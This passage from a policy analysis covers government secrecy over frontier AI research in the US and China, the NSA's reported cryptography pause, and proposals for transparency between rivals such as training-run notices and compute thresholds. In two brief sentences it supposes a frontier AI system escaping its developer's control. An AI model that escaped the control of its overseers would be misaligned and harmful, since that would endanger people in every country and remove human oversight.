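An informal request needs no legal authority and can cover anything a company agrees to withhold or delay. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration, describes the Anthropic order as an implicit threat to other companies. OpenAI might have agreed even without a threat, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news".

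The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing someone's speech. Persuasion is hard to distinguish from coercion when the government has just cut off a competitor's product. A company that depends on the government's goodwill is also unlikely to sue.

### Research the government pays for

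National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) gives academic scientists a protection that company laboratories lack. President Reagan issued it in September 1985, after several years of argument over whether Soviet scientists were learning too much from American universities. The directive applies to fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development.

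The directive keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind, the government must classify it. Otherwise, agencies may restrict how scientists conduct or report the work only where a statute, such as the export control law, allows it. The aim was to stop officials from creating a vague category of research that was unclassified but too sensitive to publish.

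Under NSDD-189, a university team with a federal grant can publish a better training method unless the government classifies it. The directive would not protect a team at OpenAI that found the same method, because the company's work is private and proprietary. The directive is presidential policy, so a later president can replace it without asking Congress. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed it in 2001, after the September 11 attacks revived the argument for restricting research.

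### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects company researchers as well as academics. Mark and Scher think classifying dangerous AI research is sound policy, but they expect courts to treat a ban on publishing it as a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional.

To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Justice Potter Stewart used those words in 1971 in the Pentagon Papers case, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Classifying a document does not by itself let the government stop a newspaper from printing it.

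The government briefly won one such case in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that free speech would not survive a nuclear war. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

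Mark and Scher doubt that AI research would meet the same test. In September 2025, they thought nobody had yet shown that AI could cause destruction comparable to a hydrogen bomb's, whereas the judge in 1979 knew what such a bomb could do. The government has better evidence now, at least about code-breaking. A judge would probably find a working attack on internet encryption easier to assess than a prediction that a future AI will escape control.

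First Amendment protection also varies with the kind of information. Mark and Scher think it probably covers training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. If they are right, the government would have the most trouble suppressing algorithmic insights, which Aschenbrenner wants to lock down first. Courts might give commercial research less protection than academic research, but the Supreme Court has never settled how far software counts as speech.

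These limits matter mainly when someone wants to publish. A laboratory that already keeps its methods secret has no reason to challenge an order to keep them secret. A lawsuit is more likely to come from a university researcher, a journalist or a former employee.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

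Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

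The order's secrecy applies to the government's tests. The order does not classify a company's research, and the government must keep any model it receives confidential. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and a company that received a classified result could not publish it in a system card. The US government would also have to declassify such a result, or formally authorise its release, before giving it to China as part of a shared evaluation.

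The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 13 October the framework was still not public, and Conner's list of open questions included which models it covered and who could read it.

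In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary review system could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short. Developers who did take part might face detailed questions about architecture and training data. Collecting their answers in federal computer systems could give hackers a new target, so the review might make secrets easier to steal.

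Critics doubt that the system is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress calls it licensing in all but name, citing the export order against Anthropic and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. Conner wrote that analysis too, so it does not independently support his October article. But VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, without naming them. If that is right, officials have used more power over releases than the order gives them.

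Courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in a statute, according to a Just Security analysis of the order. Even with a statute, Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models would need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and that the government would have to justify any refusal. Clear standards would be hard to provide if the threshold were classified. Prompt decisions would need a firm deadline, but Tech Policy Press found that the government had not defined when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out.

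### The cryptography pause

The NSA intervened in code-breaking research through informal requests, and went further than the executive order by stopping research as well as delaying releases. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

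Anthropic has held back AI-powered cryptography work since October, according to one source in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's research in this area had practically stopped by November. According to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

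The most recent reports, from 6 and 7 December, describe a mixture of voluntary steps, requests and proposals:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restricting access to the findings and withholding the methods | In effect at Anthropic and OpenAI, which announced it |
| Pausing AI-assisted cryptography research | In effect at three companies, according to unnamed sources |
| Confining further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA | Reported request |
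| Security clearances for sensitive cryptography research | Proposal |
| Giving the NSA a first look at significant findings | Proposal |
| Limiting commercial users' ability to find cryptographic weaknesses | Proposal, though Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding safeguards |

The NSA has shown its proposed rules to the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends them as formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI does not mention a pause, but Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research and who sees the results. He described encryption as something of a special case, so his support may not extend to other AI research.

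If the NSA wanted to make the rules binding, it could offer the companies contracts and require clearances for the work. The reported request for a small team may be a step toward this. If that team worked for the NSA or under its control, the government would have a much stronger claim to classify the results. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers feared this because they could lose access to their own discoveries.

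The Commerce Department could act without the companies' consent. Its control list already covers unpublished technology for equipment and software that defeats encryption, but it is less clear whether a purely mathematical discovery qualifies. The government tried to control many encryption programs in the 1990s and eventually gave up. Clearances for AI-assisted code-breaking would be the strictest US restriction on cryptography since then, according to Reuters.

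Either approach would be harder to extend to universities. Under NSDD-189, the government could restrict federally funded fundamental research only by classifying it, unless a statute allowed some other restriction. A mathematician working without federal money or a clearance could publish a new attack and rely on the First Amendment.

The government kept the methods secret but warned the public about the danger. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not specify which existing systems were affected. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Defenders can switch encryption without knowing how the attack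 works, so it is easier to combine secrecy with a public warning here than for many other AI dangers.

### China

China's government has broader legal powers over private research. Its state secrets law, revised in February 2024, covers science and technology and obliges every company and citizen to protect state secrets. Unlike American classification, the law can apply even if the government neither owns the information nor paid for the work. People with access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and the law restricts their travel and new jobs for a period after they leave their posts. The revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked.

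China requires inventors to get a security review before seeking a foreign patent for an invention made there. It also restricts technology exports, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its export control list, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

The Chinese government has also reportedly limited researchers' contact with foreigners. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared the travelers might reveal confidential information or that the US might detain them. Those who did travel were to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The Information reported soon after that the AI company DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. These reports describe informal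 instructions and company policies, and do not show that officials had classified the researchers' work.

Chinese companies have released the weights of many of their best models. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, modify and sell it, with a paper explaining the main training methods. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have also released leading models openly. Open release helps companies with less computing power win users abroad, since customers can run the models on their own machines.

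Travel restrictions can still protect a company's secrets when it publishes its model weights. Weights let outsiders use and study a finished model, but DeepSeek did not release its training data or its full training code. Its engineers also know which experiments failed, what chips the company has and what it plans to build next.

The Chinese government could stop open releases if it decided that a model was too valuable or dangerous to share. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to overturn such an order in court, whereas an American company could at least argue that the First Amendment protected its research.

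## The case for transparency between rivals

If Washington and Beijing both use their powers to hide AI research, each will know less about what the other is building. Advocates of transparency think this is dangerous even if neither government wants a conflict. A government that cannot see its rival's projects will prepare for the worst. The rival will see those preparations as hostile and speed up too, and both will race harder than either wanted. Exchanging information could slow this process, because some of what each side fears is not happening.

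### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, but Britain could not build a navy large enough to protect its shipping without also threatening every country with a coast.

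Governments caught in the dilemma can overlook restraint. A 1903 British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would.

Jervis explains the choice with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Each hunter would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will leave first to catch a rabbit.

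Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrain its AI programme. It scores the outcomes at 4 if both sides show restraint, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it shows restraint while its rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better if *p* is above 50%.

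If the government thinks that falling behind means subjugation, it might score that outcome at −5 instead of 1. It would then need to be more than 87.5% sure that its rival would cooperate. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the dilemma. When American advisers debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought it would make catastrophe almost certain. Aschenbrenner takes the supporters' view of superintelligence.

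Transparency can raise *p* by providing evidence that the rival is showing restraint. It can also give early warning that the restraint has ended, which reduces the harm from misplaced trust because the government has time to respond. If early warning improved the worst score from −5 to −1, the government would need to be only 75% sure. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related point that countries confident they could retaliate after an attack are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

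This argument assumes that each government would rather both hold back than win the race. If one of them prefers winning, the situation becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Information can then help only if the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and each can punish the other for racing.

Governments also tend to assume their good intentions are obvious. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was proof of Soviet aggression. A US official who sees an American lead in AI as purely defensive could misread Chinese alarm in the same way.

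### Why AI could make it worse

Governments assess one another's capabilities and intentions, and AI makes both harder to judge. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), argue that military power becomes harder to compare as it moves into software. Satellite images can show a missile silo or a data centre, but not how good a model is. Shoker and colleagues note that developers often discover a model's new capabilities only in tests after training, so a state could understate its progress by honest mistake.

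Horowitz and Scharre think AI might also have the opposite effect, by analysing intelligence so well that governments understand each other's forces better than before.

A model that finds flaws in software can help to repair a network or to attack it, which makes a rival's intentions harder to judge. Arms control has usually relied on distinguishing malicious uses of a technology from civilian ones. According to an article in Lawfare, lying is easier when the technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

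Secrecy can look like preparation for an attack. The NSA may have wanted only to prevent theft when it reportedly asked American laboratories to restrict their code-breaking research, but Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the United States was preparing to read their communications. American officials could be just as suspicious of China's travel restrictions on its AI researchers.

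Fear of a rival's progress can also lead a government to neglect safety. Horowitz and Scharre warn of a "race to the bottom", in which militaries cut testing short because they believe others are doing the same. This can happen even if the belief is false. If each side could see that the other was still testing carefully, both would have less reason to hurry.

### Proposals for military AI

Horowitz and Scharre list possible confidence-building measures for military uses of AI, such as drones and decision aids, and give the drawbacks of each. They offer the measures as ideas for study and do not endorse any particular one. When they wrote, they considered talk of an AI arms race overblown.

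The easiest form of transparency is conversation. Academics can hold unofficial meetings, known as Track II dialogues, that don't commit their governments to anything. Direct talks between militaries are more useful in a crisis. If one country sends an autonomous ship into disputed waters, the other can ask privately how the ship will behave, without either having to look tough in public.

States could also publish how they test military AI without revealing what their systems can do. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of weapons. It encourages other countries to conduct strict reviews but keeps its own reviews of particular weapons confidential.

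A more ambitious proposal is an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces. Outsiders could see whether a drone kept to the rules even though they couldn't inspect its code. Frontier AI research lacks this advantage, because a model in training does nothing that a foreign observer can watch.

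Measures that improve safety can also strengthen an adversary. If China learned better testing methods from the United States, its military AI would have fewer accidents and also work better in a war. Horowitz and Scharre say a government must weigh the danger of a rival having reliable systems against the danger of that rival having unreliable ones. The case for sharing is probably stronger for frontier AI than for drones, since a frontier system that escaped its developer's control could harm every country.

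### The 2023 workshop's six measures

The workshop that OpenAI and Berkeley hosted in 2023 dealt with general-purpose models and so came closer to frontier research. Shoker and colleagues describe six measures:

- **Crisis hotlines** would let leaders ask whether a person or an AI system caused an incident, and whether anyone intended it.
- **Incident sharing** would warn others about newly discovered dangers and large-scale misuse.
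- **Model, transparency and system cards** would show other countries what a developer's own tests had found.
- **Content provenance and watermarks** would help governments recognise AI-generated material, such as the fake video of March 2022 in which President Zelenskyy told Ukrainian soldiers to surrender.
- **Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises** would bring experts together to look for a model's weaknesses and to rehearse a crisis.
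- **Dataset and evaluation sharing** would let developers in different countries use the same material to test their models.

The measures work better together. A system card often describes a version of the model that outsiders cannot use, so they cannot repeat the tests. Shoker and colleagues therefore want joint red teaming to back up the cards.

Such measures are also fairly easy to start. A few parties can agree on them without a large conference, and governments can change or drop them as the technology develops. Companies could carry out many of them directly. States that distrust each other could begin with modest exchanges and turn them into formal rules later.

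A hotline is useful only if someone answers it. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues relay several explanations from researchers, including that the Chinese military sees transparency as a disadvantage and that its officers avoid delivering news for which they might be blamed. A weaker military may also prefer to keep a stronger one guessing.

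The proceedings list no author affiliated with a Chinese institution. The six measures are therefore what a mostly American group of experts thought was worth offering, and they are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

### What governments say they would accept

The United Nations study by Puscas provides some evidence about governments. In May 2024, delegates from every UN regional group scored possible measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. The table shows some of the average scores.

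| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices for testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
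| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates were most willing to accept national strategies, which cost little and reveal little. They expected principles for the riskiest uses to have more impact but found them less acceptable. They also found paying for other countries' legal reviews more acceptable (3.3) than publishing information about their own. Military talks scored well on both acceptability and expected impact.

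Puscas calls the results illustrative, and many of the differences are only a few tenths of a point. None of the measures would have required a government to disclose a training run or the results of its tests. The survey suggests that states are willing to talk about AI, but doesn't show that they would reveal much about their most advanced research.

### First step or part of a binding limit

Supporters of transparency disagree about whether it should come before binding limits or alongside them. Puscas found the same division in UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement and several other states insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace a treaty. Türkiye wanted to give the measures priority and proceed step by step. The United Kingdom argued that a treaty could not replace the measures, and that states would need them even if they later agreed on a treaty.

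Plans for frontier AI divide in a similar way:

| Plan | Role of transparency | What states or companies would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | First step | Whatever states volunteer, such as testing procedures |
| Shoker and colleagues | First step that could grow into formal rules | Incidents, system cards and evaluations |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Part of a treaty | Computing use, chip sales and large training runs |
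| *A Narrow Path* | Part of a 20-year moratorium | Enough to enforce the moratorium |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | A stage on the way to a ban, then part of it | Training runs and computing clusters above low thresholds |

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the review, cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers use, and firms would report sales and purchases of AI hardware. Authorities could check these reports against customs records, electricity use and on-site inspections.

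*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would stop work on the most powerful models for 20 years while governments built institutions to manage them. Disclosure would help governments enforce the moratorium.

MIRI's plan is the most demanding of these and would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft would require monitoring of any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and ban training above 10<sup>24</sup>, or above 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of an existing model. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 20 times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

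The draft also covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. Sixteen of these chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach the monitoring threshold in about 18 days and the threshold for the ban in about five years. Governments would therefore need information from many universities and small companies as well as the leading laboratories.

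Voluntary exchanges of information are easier to agree on than binding limits, but they can correct only mistaken fears. If each government learns that the other really is racing, the exchange doesn't oblige either of them to stop. A binding limit creates that obligation and gives inspectors something definite to check, but governments must trust each other, or the inspections, far more before they sign one.

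### Openness to everyone

In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), the Danish physicist Niels Bohr called for an "open world" in which everyone, not only governments, could learn about social conditions, technical projects and military preparations in every country.

Bohr had developed the argument during the Second World War, after he escaped from occupied Denmark and learned of the Anglo-American bomb project. In July 1944 he warned President Roosevelt that the bomb's permanent danger to everyone might outweigh any temporary advantage it gave. Bohr thought that preventing a secret competition would take far-reaching openness about industry and military preparations, and that countries would accept this only if they also received a guarantee of common security.

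Niels Bohr wanted the leading side to offer information first, because it had the most valuable information to give, and to do so before the bomb was finished. If it waited until competing projects were well advanced, the offer might look like an attempt at coercion. The initial talks would not have to reveal how to build a bomb. Governments could ask each other what they would do if the well-known possibilities of atomic physics became real.

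By 1950, UN negotiations on atomic weapons had failed. Niels Bohr concluded that openness had to come first, because governments would not agree on controls while they distrusted each other. He believed that even a rejected offer of openness would help, since a government that refused would seem to lack confidence in its own cause. The Korean War began 16 days after his open letter to the UN, and the great powers did not take up his proposal. The Soviet Union did open parts of its weapons programme to foreign scrutiny in 1986–89, and the physicist Frank von Hippel, in an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), credits this with helping to end the nuclear arms race.

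Bohr thought inspectors could control atomic weapons partly because producing the material inside them took a special kind of industrial effort, whatever technical refinements a country made. Data centres are also hard to hide, but better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. Total research transparency, which METR's essay discusses, would expose the algorithms too.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom mainly considers developers who publish their code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as they can. Outsiders could then help find dangers. Bostrom thinks their help may matter more for safety than for performance, because developers can measure how well a system works but easily deceive themselves about how safe it is. Developers who expected to share in the benefits would also have less reason to rush.

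But he also makes a strong argument against openness. If everyone has the same algorithms, only data and computing power separate the competitors, and more of them will be close to the front. The leader then has no time to spare for safety, as Aschenbrenner would argue seven years later, and would fall behind if it used a safety method that made its AI much slower.

Bostrom therefore judges each kind of openness separately. He favours sharing safety techniques if this does not reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but could intensify the race. Openness about science and code worries him most in the final stages before superintelligence. A developer could publish now and stop later, but then publishing now would not credibly commit it to sharing the benefits.

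His objection is weaker if rivals have agreed to slow down together, because the leader then does not need secrecy to pause safely. *AI 2040: Plan A* combines total research transparency with a verified deal of this kind. Without such a deal, a leader that published everything would give up its lead, and the race would continue.

### Objections and replies

Opponents of these measures point out that states can lie. States can also be careless, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention have shown. Puscas reports that many fail to submit their declarations and some submit wrong information because they are short of time or their agencies do not coordinate. An honest mistake can look like deception and leave the other side more suspicious.

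Supporters reply that a declaration doesn't need to be perfect to be useful. Jervis similarly argues that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee that a rival will stay peaceful, but that inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of coming dangers. States can start by declaring facts that are hard to fake, such as the location of large data centres, and reveal more if these turn out to be true. A state that lies also takes a risk, since exposure would discredit everything else it had declared. This reply works better for buildings than for algorithms, because a rival could lie about its algorithms with little fear of discovery.

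A rival could also learn from disclosure that it is behind, and try harder. Bostrom's doubts about openness on capabilities rest on this possibility. The usual reply is that a government without information may imagine something worse than the truth. China can already test the models that American companies sell, so it knows roughly how far ahead they are. But it cannot see the unreleased models, and it may well overestimate them.

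The leader can also pair bad news with reassurance. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, he stressed to Kennedy that the Soviets knew they could not successfully attack the United States. Around the same time, some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because it would then have less to fear from a surprise attack. An American government could similarly reassure China by offering it a share of the benefits of advanced AI or help with defending its networks.

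But transparency reassures a rival only when the truth is less frightening than what the rival already believes. If the United States really were months from a decisive advantage, an accurate disclosure would alarm China more than silence would.

A state that is behind might also use talks to catch up. Jervis warns that leaders who worry about the security dilemma can mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as the British did with Hitler. Horowitz and Scharre think democracies are especially vulnerable because they are more likely to keep the agreements they sign. A democracy that slowed its military AI development under a code of conduct could fall behind a rival that cheated.

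But talks alone do not slow anyone down. If American laboratories keep working at full speed while diplomats meet, China gains only the information the United States chooses to disclose, and the United States learns something in return. The danger arises when the leading country pauses before it can check that its rival has paused too. Jervis suggests dividing a large bargain into small exchanges, so that each side risks little at a time and can stop if the other cheats.

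Small exchanges build trust slowly, however. Rivals that traded data once a year might need a decade to build much trust, and many people in the field expect superintelligence sooner than that. Governments would have to exchange information much more often, or start while both sides still think the race is far from over.

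## How notifications, data exchanges and shared evaluations would work

States that want to build trust through small exchanges have to settle who reports what, to whom and how soon. The Vienna Document sets such rules for European armies. A state planning an exercise with at least 9,000 troops must tell the other members the exercise's purpose, dates, location and size at least 42 days ahead. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI training runs, but rival governments could borrow from the reporting rules that the European Union and the United States have each written for AI companies.

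### Notice of a training run

A company planning a training run above the compute threshold would report it to its own government, which would pass an agreed part of the report to the rival government. The European and American rules cover only the company's report.

The timing of a notification matters because a large training run can be short. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the company gets 40% of their top speed. The cluster then performs 100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the company reported the run only after passing 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the rival might not hear about it until training was over.

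The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the two weeks will often begin before training does. The developer may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model for systemic risks, protect its weights and report serious incidents.

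The Act also covers foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so the Commission can receive notices from both American and Chinese developers. The Commission must protect their trade secrets and has no duty to pass the notices to Washington or Beijing. The Act generally does not cover models that companies use only for their own research or that militaries use.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher general threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and what their safety tests had found. Companies also had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, the same capacity as the cluster in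 the example.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning this into quarterly reports that would also cover activity planned for the next six months. Companies would have 30 days to answer the department's questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal.

The thresholds in these rules and in MIRI's draft treaty differ enormously in practice:

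| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Time for the example cluster to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring | 10<sup>22</sup> | About 4 minutes |
| MIRI's draft treaty, ban | 10<sup>24</sup> | About 7 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | About 3 days |
| US order of 2023, revoked | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 29 days |

A notice of a training run sent to a rival government could be much shorter than a report to a regulator. It could name the developer and an official to contact, and give the start date, the model's general purpose and the expected computation to the nearest power of ten. The rival does not need the model's architecture or training data to know that a run is coming. The rival could ask a few agreed questions, such as whether a military agency is paying for the run, and the developer's government would have to reply before training began. If the run then grew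 tenfold or its purpose changed, the developer's government would send a correction.

The recipient would have no power to stop the run. It could ask for talks, compare the notice with its own intelligence, or start a larger run itself. It would need a way to check that the notice was true.

### Why 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a poor trigger

A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would now miss many of the models it was meant to catch. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Under the Biden order, Anthropic might have had to report its clusters, but these training runs would have been too small to require a report.

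Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If they cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in late 2023 would need about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, which is also below the EU's threshold.

Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Such errors could cause distrust between rivals even if both were honest. A Chinese analyst who trusted the estimates would have expected notices that Anthropic was not required to send, and might have concluded that the United States was cheating.

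Governments could lower the threshold every year or two, but each cut would add companies and universities that pose little danger. The research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> operations by mid-2025. Both governments would also have to agree on every change, and one of them might benefit from leaving the threshold unchanged.

Developers can also split their work. A company could use 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and the same number to improve it. Neither run would reach 10<sup>26</sup>, but the total would. The EU avoids this problem by counting all the computation that went into a model.

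A compute threshold still has advantages. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts, and it can report the amount without revealing what the model can do. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a government that knows where a rival's computing power is going knows something important about that rival.

### Triggers based on capability

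A rule could instead require notice of any model that passes an agreed test, however little computation it used. For example, the two governments might choose a set of network intrusion tasks and require a notice whenever a model completes half of them.

A notice triggered by a model's capabilities would usually arrive later than one based on computation, because it has to wait for test results. Developers could test unfinished versions every week or two, but might still miss an ability that appeared only after further training. A capability trigger therefore gives less warning of a training run, but more information about why the run matters.

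It also reveals more, because even a notice with no details would show the rival that the sender had a model above the line. If the rival trusted the sender to comply, the absence of a notice would also show that the sender had no such model yet. A government that wanted to hide its strengths and weaknesses would dislike both results.

The governments would have to agree on the test as well. If developers could see the tasks, they could train a model to pass or fail them. If a neutral body kept the tasks secret, it would need access to each side's unreleased models. The United States already uses a capability threshold in its review of cyber models, but has classified that threshold, so China could not use it to decide when to send a notice.

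The capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) warned in November. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that any rule based on what models can do depends on accurate evaluations. Two governments that disagreed about a score might each accuse the other of manipulating it.

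METR found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that judging whether AI is speeding up AI research takes much more than a test score. Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A Chinese official would have even less reason than an American reader to accept such conclusions without the evidence.

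Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of pretraining loss and proposed using it to set limits. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's record in reply and offered to work on shared measures.

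Loss is a single number that researchers can forecast before a run ends, but two laboratories can compare their losses only if they measure them on the same text. Loss also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code, so a developer could stay within a loss limit and still make its model much better at breaking into networks. If a notice included both the loss and the amount of computation, a rival could work out how efficient the sender's algorithms were, though not how they worked.

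The EU uses both kinds of trigger. The Commission can place a model below 10<sup>25</sup> operations under the stricter rules because of its test results, its number of users or other criteria. Rival states could similarly give notice of large training runs in advance and report any dangerous capabilities later. They would then also report a small run that produced a dangerous model, but only after the run.

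### Regular exchanges of data

Under New START, the nuclear treaty in force from 2011 to 2026, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and bases every six months and reported most changes within five days. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

For AI, each government could declare its large data centres twice a year, listing the operator, general location, power supply, and number and type of chips at each. It could report new sites and large chip deliveries within days. The recipient could compare the list with satellite images and trade records, and ask about any missing sites.

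The declarations would also help check notices of training runs. The cluster in the example can perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year, enough for 12 runs of 10<sup>26</sup>. If its government had given notice of only two such runs, they would account for 58 days, and the rival would want to know how the chips were used for the other 307. They might have been running models for customers, running small experiments or training a secret model.

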